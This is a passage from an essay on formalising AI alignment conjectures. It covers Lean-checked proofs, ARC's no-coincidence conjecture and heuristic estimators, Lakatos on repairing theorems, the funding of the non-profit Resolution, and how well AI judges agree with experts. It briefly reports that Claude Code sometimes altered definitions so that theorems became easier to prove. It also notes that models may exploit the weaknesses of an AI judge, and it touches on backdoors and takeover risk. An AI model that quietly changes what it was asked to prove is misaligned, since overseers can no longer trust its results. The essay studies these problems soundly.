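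For each piece of research, the mathematician would write a short article containing only definitions and claims, in ordinary mathematical language. A Lean file would state the same claims with the proofs left blank, alongside simple lemmas that test the definitions. AI systems would fill in the proofs in a separate file, and the tool Comparator would check that those proofs prove exactly the original claims. A reader could then trust the result after reading the article and the Lean statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

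The rule exists because nobody has a reliable tool for checking whether a formal statement means what it should. The proposer had already seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. In *Formal Conjectures*, by contrast, most recent statements come from people using AI tools, and human experts review every one. This scales better, but a reviewer who sees a plausible statement may miss an error that they would have noticed while writing it. An optional experiment in the proposal would help by testing how well people spot deliberately misleading formalisations.

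The proposer asked for at least $7,000 for two months' work and at most $30,000 for six. Donors could still pledge money in late July 2026, and it is unclear whether the project received any. The proposer also concedes that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. Formalising old results would not directly supply new definitions or conjectures, though it might show which of those results have definitions that work.

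### Proofs, counterexamples and constructions for alignment

An AI prover could give alignment researchers a proof, a counterexample or a construction, such as a verifier or an estimator. The kind of statement determines what each can settle.

| | Proof | Counterexample | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal conjecture | Settles it | Settles a "for all" claim if it comes with a proof that it works | Settles a "there exists" claim if it comes with a proof that it works |
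| Semi-formal principle | Settles only a version that defines every term | Settles only a version that defines every term | Possible, but people must judge whether it fits the undefined term |
| List of requirements | Can show that a precise version of the list is impossible to meet | Can defeat a proposed solution | Solves the problem if people accept it |

The Jacobian conjecture is a "for all" claim, so one map was enough to refute it. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture begins with "there exists a verifier", so refuting it means showing that every possible verifier fails, which no single circuit can do. An AI prover may never prove or refute the conjecture, because ARC suspects that the standard axioms can't prove it, and a refutation would show that P differs from NP.

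A prover given the conjecture exactly as ARC printed it might still refute it, because the 99% clause fails for n = 1. The refutation would be valid, but ARC would learn nothing from it. *Formal Conjectures* had the same kind of error in its statement of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green, which the source meant only for sufficiently large numbers. Before giving the conjecture to a prover, somebody would have to exclude small cases or use De Bona's wording. They would also have to define "polynomial time" in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* says that gaps in Mathlib limit which problems it can state. Well over half of its statements concern number theory, while only 122 fall under information, communication and circuits.

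A particular verifier is a more realistic goal, and AI provers could help to test one. A prover would attack the second requirement by searching for advice strings that make the verifier accept random circuits. Anyone can confirm each success by running the verifier, and if more than 1% of random circuits have such a string, the verifier fails. The first requirement is harder to test, because when a circuit has no hits and the prover finds no advice string that works for it, one may still exist. A computer could try every string only for very small circuits. Surviving both kinds of attack would not prove a verifier correct, but ARC would still find such a verifier more useful than a proof that one exists. If that proof were as opaque as 17 million lines of Lean, it would establish that explanations exist without supplying a language for them.

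The matching sampling principle uses the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. If somebody drops the word to formalize the principle, a prover can return ordinary sampling, and Lean will accept it. Provers are useful for narrower claims about a specific algorithm and a specific kind of network, such as whether Wu and colleagues' theorem extends to ReLU networks. Once somebody specifies the allowed error and running time, that question is formal, and an AI prover could settle it without a definition of "mechanistic".

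In the natural latents bounty, AI models could help prove a semi-formal claim once a fixed constant had replaced the word "roughly" and made the claim formal. People still had to decide whether the constant they got was good enough.

A proof about a list of requirements usually leads people to revise the list, as Neyman's theorem did for heuristic estimators. AI provers could speed this up by checking each new list for contradictions and trivial solutions before anybody spends months on it. If a prover found an estimator that met every formal requirement, people would still have to decide whether to accept it.

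ELK gives a prover even less to work with, because its central requirement is about what a model "knows". An AI system could play either role in the builder-breaker game, proposing training strategies or describing worlds in which they fail. But no proof assistant can check whether the reporter's answers in such a world contradict what it knew, so a person, or an AI system that people trust, would have to judge each round.

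## What makes a conjecture worth having, and who judges

Alignment researchers have no agreed standards for choosing a conjecture, but the cases so far suggest five:

- Defined terms: every term has an exact meaning, so nobody has to ask the author whether a proof counts.
- No cheap route: nobody can prove or refute the statement in a way that reveals nothing about the worry behind it.
- Fidelity: the statement captures that worry.
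- Consequences: whichever way the answer falls, somebody would change what they do.
- Visible progress: people can solve part of the problem, and others can tell that they have.

| | Defined terms | No cheap route | Fidelity | Consequences | Visible progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | No: "knows" | People must judge each proposal | High | A solution would change training | Little: known proposals fail |
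| Backdoor game | Yes | None known | Partial: the trigger is random | A reason to watch training | Yes: several theorems |
| Heuristic estimators | Partly | Stored answers pass a fixed list | Fairly high | ARC's early plans needed one | Some: partial estimators |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Yes | The 99% clause fails for n = 1 | Partial: circuits replace networks | ARC might change direction | Little: easier variants only |
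| Matching sampling principle | No: "mechanistic" | Sampling, if ARC drops that word | Partial: rare failures can escape it | ARC's plan depends on it | Yes: one architecture at a time |
| Debate theorems | Yes | None known | Partial: people are not oracles | Which arguments to reward | Yes: fewer assumptions each time |
| Power-seeking theorem | Yes | Largely a count of outcomes | Low for trained systems | Few: developers choose rewards | Yes: no longer needs optimality |
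| Natural latents bounty | Once a constant replaced "roughly" | A constant chosen per distribution | Distant: compares two definitions | Small: a simpler theory | Yes: the constant fell to 96 |

None of these cases fully meets all five standards. The statements whose terms are all defined tend to do worst on fidelity, because an exact definition is easiest to write for a version of the problem that omits the hard part. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty leaves out the question of mismatched concepts, and the backdoor game can't cover a good output that arises for the wrong reason.

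Fidelity also makes progress harder to measure. ARC can measure its progress most easily on networks with random weights, but people worry about trained networks.

A conjecture can also have large consequences but be unlikely to be resolved. The no-coincidence conjecture may be an example, because it would be so hard to prove or refute. ARC will probably have to learn from weaker evidence, such as finding a verifier that survives many attacks, or searching for years without finding one.

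### Repair and evasion

When somebody finds a trivial solution, researchers usually change the statement. This can be good practice, or it can be a way of never being wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined the difference in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), which follows an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2.

Here V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student then proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. All three numbers double, so V − E + F is 4.

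One response is to insist that the hollow cube was never a proper solid. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and people can repeat it for every new counterexample. Another response is to claim the formula only for convex solids, which have no dents or holes. That claim is true, but it excludes many other solids that obey the formula, and it doesn't explain why the hollow cube fails. Lakatos prefers to find the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample. The proof in the book removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube because its surface consists of two separate pieces. The repaired theorem applies only to solids that allow this step.

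ARC's switch from ordinary to reversible circuits was a repair of this kind, because it fixed the step that had failed, which assumed that random circuits behave like random functions. ARC also repaired the matching sampling principle by adding the random context. It could instead have dismissed an estimator that copies the answer from π as "not mechanistic", but that would have been monster-barring.

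Lorell's repair of the lemma about natural latents is harder to classify. Choosing a new measure of error because the lemma holds for it looks like evasion, but he said it might be the wrong measure and kept working on the original conjecture.

In later work, Lakatos judged whole series of revisions. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only accommodate past failures. The debate theorems do well by this test. Stability was first assumed because one proof needed it, and Li and colleagues then showed that debate requires something like it. The requirements for heuristic estimators do worse, because ARC has weakened them after several negative results and still has no estimator that meets them.

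Researchers can guard against evasion by saying in advance which refutations would count. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has done this only in part. In presenting the no-coincidence conjecture, ARC writes that it isn't wedded to the formulation and ultimately cares about an informal claim, that one can always point to structure that explains a very surprising property of a circuit. This is candid, but researchers could keep holding the informal claim no matter how many formal versions were refuted.

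### Should researchers formalise early?

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving describes three ways to study a superintelligent system before it exists. Researchers can train models that come as close to it as possible, design small experiments around an obstacle they expect to appear later, or write down a mathematical model of the future system and reason about that. Irving says AI companies mostly take the first approach and do hardly any theory.

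Irving distrusts extrapolation from current models partly because of failures he has seen. Around 2022 his team at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. This is one anecdote about an old model. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving agreed that they may, but thought developers were relying too heavily on that generalisation.

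In 2026 Irving helped found a non-profit called Sequent to pursue this kind of theory on a large scale. Its other founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. Clark reported the launch in June in *Import AI 461*. Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed the non-profit Resolution because, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a formal verification start-up had launched under the name Sequent about a month before them.

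The launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, sets a target of 40 to 80 staff within two years. They will work on several lines of research at once, including scalable oversight, learning theory and heuristic arguments, and the founders accept that all of them could fail. The founders plan, in part, to prove that a training method leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, given enough data and training time and some assumptions about how training works. They hope to move real training closer to the conditions of the theorems, though they don't expect to prove the result for neural networks themselves.

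Resolution also plans to automate much of its research. Its founders see theory as a useful way to filter the results, because AI systems can produce more promising-looking results than people can check, and a proof is harder to fake than an experiment. They write that a proof is worth a thousand experiments, and that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds. They offer no evidence for these ratios, which are presumably rhetorical. They also concede that their proofs will be about toy settings, so a further experiment could always add confidence.

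In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. People would then need another approach. He thinks they could probably delay dangerous systems by months or years, but not decades, and would spend much of that time on immediate threats. He also doubts that watching the old methods fail would suggest new ones. These are good reasons to do theory early, though not necessarily to settle definitions early.

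Cryptography offers a precedent for early definitions. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a precise definition of secure encryption, which roughly requires that an efficient eavesdropper learn nothing useful about a message from its encrypted form. A public-key scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails this test. If the message is either "yes" or "no", the eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches. The definition exposed a weakness in admired schemes and gave designers a standard to meet.

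A concept can be useful before it has an exact definition. Mathematicians used calculus successfully for about 150 years before they defined a limit exactly. Christiano and colleagues took a similar view of "knows" in ELK. Experiments can also reveal problems that theorists haven't thought of. Irving points out that obfuscated arguments first turned up in debates between people, although a theoretical model of them is easy to write down.

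Formal work may also attract researchers to whatever they can prove. Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof and so reward an AI system for finding it. If theorems become easy to produce, this could distort the research by leaving the field with many theorems about the settings that are easiest to describe.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Proving a theorem is crisp, because experts reliably agree on whether somebody has succeeded. Deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy, because reasonable experts may disagree. Researchers can't safely test whether an advanced system would cause serious harm by giving it the chance, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty. Judging how much a substitute reveals about the real system is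 fuzzy. A theorem about a toy setting is also a substitute, so formalising a worry still requires a fuzzy judgement about which statement to choose. Irving co-authored the paper, so at least one founder of Resolution takes this problem seriously.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a bad definition does. Little was lost when ARC abandoned its versions about triangles and Boolean circuits, because nobody else depended on them. The power-seeking theorem did more harm, because readers applied it to real AI systems that its definitions didn't cover. Early formalisation therefore seems worth the risk when researchers treat their definitions as provisional and state plainly what those definitions leave out.

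### Can a statement about a computation capture alignment?

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to delete a folder. Deleting it is helpful if she wants to free up space, but a disaster if she has forgotten that the folder holds the only copy of her thesis. An assistant that never looks inside the folder performs the same calculation in both cases.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that alignment is a relation among a model, the people it serves, their intentions, the context, and what happens in the world as a result. To use an explanation of a network for alignment, somebody has to decide which differences between calculations matter. In the commenter's view, nothing inside the network can settle this, because it depends on whose purposes count, over what period, and what those people would have wanted if they had known more.

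The commenter also criticises the common habit in alignment research of putting all of this into an abstraction, such as a reward function, a catastrophe detector or an input distribution, and then reasoning rigorously about everything else. The formula for p in ARC's work on rare failures is an example, since it takes the detector C and the distribution D as given.

Nobody in the discussion answers this comment directly. The best reply is to accept that alignment is a relation and include the person and the context in the formal statement. Let A(M, h, c) be 1 if the model M acts as person h would want in context c, and 0 otherwise. If we fix the person and a distribution of contexts, the average of A is a number that depends only on M, and mathematicians can prove things about it. The objection therefore doesn't rule out formal statements about alignment, but it does show that somebody has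 to supply A, because no analysis of M will produce it.

A reply from ARC elsewhere in the discussion suggests a way to include people's judgement without defining their values. Developers could ask the estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. In the folder example, an investigator would talk to the user and learn about the thesis. This works only if the investigation can uncover the harm, and a system that took over might leave nothing for investigators to notice. Developers could instead ask what a large investigation would find after they had shut down every AI system. The reply calls even this "far from bulletproof".

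Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises a related difficulty. He wants an AI system to make the world better by the user's eventual judgement, without influencing the user into judging the world favourably. ARC hasn't solved the technical problem of telling whether a system has improved the world or just influenced the user's judgement of it. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align AI systems to.

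The reply is most convincing for catastrophes, which nearly everyone would recognise in nearly any context, and much less so for everyday requests, where people may not agree on what they wanted. The commenter accepts that formal guarantees can cover narrow properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without confirmation. So the two sides disagree more about how much of alignment such theorems will leave unsolved than about what theorems can do.

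Another commenter borrows engineering's distinction between verification, which checks whether a thing is right, and validation, which checks whether it is the right thing. This commenter trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise which of a set of algebraic implications were true. Lean had verified the correct answers. The probe worked well on implications written one way, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the same content was written in other templates. Lean could guarantee the answers, but not that the probe was tracking truth. The test was very small and informal, but it shows why somebody has to do the validation too.

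### Who judges

| Judge | Best placed to assess | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The people who wrote the conjecture | Whether it captures the worry they had in mind | Attachment to their own approach |
| Outside mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists | Exactness, cheap routes, links to known problems | A preference for depth over relevance |
| Funders | Whether an answer would change what people do | A preference for known names and visible growth |
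| AI systems | Contradictions and cheap routes, in large numbers | Too much credit for fluent arguments |

The people who wrote a conjecture know best which worry they meant, but after years of work they also have a stake in it. ARC's leaders have at least published some estimates that could embarrass them. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. That would require finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the method to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about their behaviour that sampling can't. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%.

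Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current value, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He bases this on intuition, and Matolcsi's estimate is far lower. But Christiano could easily have claimed more, and he acknowledges that the work is a gamble.

His prediction about failure is more useful to outsiders. Because ARC is now pursuing a specific technical bet, he sees a significant probability that, if the bet fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. Winer set no date when he wrote that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Neither has specified which result would count as failure. In the comments, ARC writes that it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. It also names as a milestone explaining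 the models in AlgZoo, its collection of very small trained networks.

One commenter then claimed to have explained them already, describing a tool that calculates the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights. The tool gets 95.3019%, the same figure as sampling. The code is private, and an AI model wrote the summary. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether the method would work on larger networks, and only ARC can say whether the method counts as mechanistic.

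The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tells complexity theorists that the no-coincidence conjecture is a natural and, as far as it knows, new weakening of NP = coNP. It also says a working verifier would be interesting in itself, because it would check heuristic arguments as a proof verifier checks proofs. Outside experts can assess both claims without any opinion about AI. Many of them think the conjecture is false, and their view deserves weight because they have no stake in ARC's success.

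Alignment researchers, however, do not always need what mathematicians value. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs are only part of this. He thought the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map was controversial because people wanted a proof they could understand, and that doubts about the theorem had little to do with it. ARC, by contrast, would accept an explanation that no human can read if a computer can use it to estimate how often a model fails.

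Thurston's experience suggests why understanding still matters to a research field. Early in his career, he proved so many results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that others began advising students to avoid the subject. He had published the theorems without explaining enough of the thinking behind them. An AI prover could drive researchers away from a field in the same way. A team that wants to know whether one model is safe may need only the answer, but researchers need to understand why a conjecture is true in order to choose what to conjecture next.

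*What is Good Mathematics?* (Terence Tao, 2007) lists more than twenty qualities, including rigour, depth, beauty and usefulness, and argues that no single scale can rank them. Tao warns that a field can decline by pursuing one of them too far. Alignment theory is at risk of two of the problems he describes: accumulating astounding conjectures on which nobody can hope to make rigorous progress, and repeatedly recasting old results in ever more technical frameworks.

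Tao's main example of good mathematics is Szemerédi's theorem, the result that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured this in 1936. Its importance became clear only over decades, as different proofs connected distant parts of mathematics and helped Ben Green and Tao prove a similar result about primes. Alignment researchers may not have decades, and they may also need answers to questions with no mathematical interest, such as whether a particular model ever triggers a particular detector.

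ARC can still use outsiders for parts of the work. Winer suggests giving separate pieces of the matching sampling principle to academics who know different kinds of function, so that one might extend the method to transformers and another to Turing machines. He says the problem of real-world data still requires too much background to give to outsiders. They may therefore see mainly the parts of the agenda that already look like ordinary mathematics.

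Funders decide which of these questions people get paid to work on. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, is Resolution's only funder for now. The $160 million grant exceeds the $100–150 million Resolution first hoped to raise. Of the grant, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

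These conditions measure growth rather than the quality of the research questions. That is understandable, because a funder can count new staff within a year, while it may take much longer to tell whether a definition is good. Six weeks also leaves little time to examine each research bet closely, so the founders' reputations presumably counted for a lot. Resolution will pass on a small part of the money to other groups, so its founders' judgement will also affect which outside work gets funded. But Resolution stayed independent of the AI companies partly because it intends to publicise any obstacles it finds, which gives it less reason than most to avoid unwelcome answers.

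### How well do experts and AI systems agree?

Christiano and Irving disagree about how soon AI systems could help with such judgements. Christiano fears that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop", optimised for short-term performance, which would leave even more work for the few people who can judge it. Irving thinks AI systems' skill at fuzzy tasks lags behind their skill at checkable ones, but not by years.

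Some evidence comes from LMCA, a dataset that the safety group Redwood Research built with Anthropic. It contains 560 short texts that take a position on a topic in philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated each argument against a detailed rubric. A model rates the same arguments, and according to Epoch AI, the model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.

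Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, estimate that the best possible judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are themselves noisy. Their index gives LMCA a weight of 60%, and a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory 20% each. If a model could score 100 on both of those, the ceiling for the whole index would be

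0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 the best model on LMCA, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect them to start levelling off near the ceiling in about a year.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), two experts agreed with each other more closely than an earlier model, GPT-5, agreed with them. The paper compares ratings of 209 arguments using a penalty that grows as ratings diverge. Oesterheld's average penalty, measured against Cooper's first ratings, was 0.139. GPT-5 had the lowest penalty of any model in that comparison, at 0.208.

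A larger group also rated 52 arguments, at first without seeing one another's ratings. Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. After discussion, the raters' final ratings differed from that average by 0.044 to 0.065 on the arguments they had all rated. The discussion may have corrected mistakes, but people who talk for hours also tend to converge whether or not they are right. The blind ratings are therefore better evidence of how much experts agree independently.

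We can't infer much about conjectures from either result. Cooper alone rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, so a high score mostly means agreement with one careful researcher. Rating an argument against a stated position is also a narrower task than deciding whether a mathematical statement captures a worry, and nobody seems to have measured how well experts agree on the latter.

AI judges also have biases. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Before any special training, the model was given arguments that an expert had rated as nearly worthless, and it scored 29% of the AI-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at least 0.9 out of 1. The model may have rewarded fluent, confident prose. Another possible explanation is that other AI judges had already filtered the AI-written arguments, so the bad ones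 that remained were those that such judges tend to overrate.

After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model gave none of these bad arguments such a high score, and its general improvement held up when the researchers reworded the arguments. The researchers still expect problems if developers train other models to score well with such a judge, because those models could learn to exploit its remaining weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about human reviewers. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly those they miss.

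They also warn that AI systems with shared weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each overlook a flaw in a conjecture 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it 0.8% of the time, but if they always overlook the same flaws, the figure is 20%. Human experts share blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, until experiments and special relativity forced them to give it up. A second opinion on a conjecture is most useful when it comes from someone likely to make different mistakes, such as a complexity theorist who expects the conjecture to be false.
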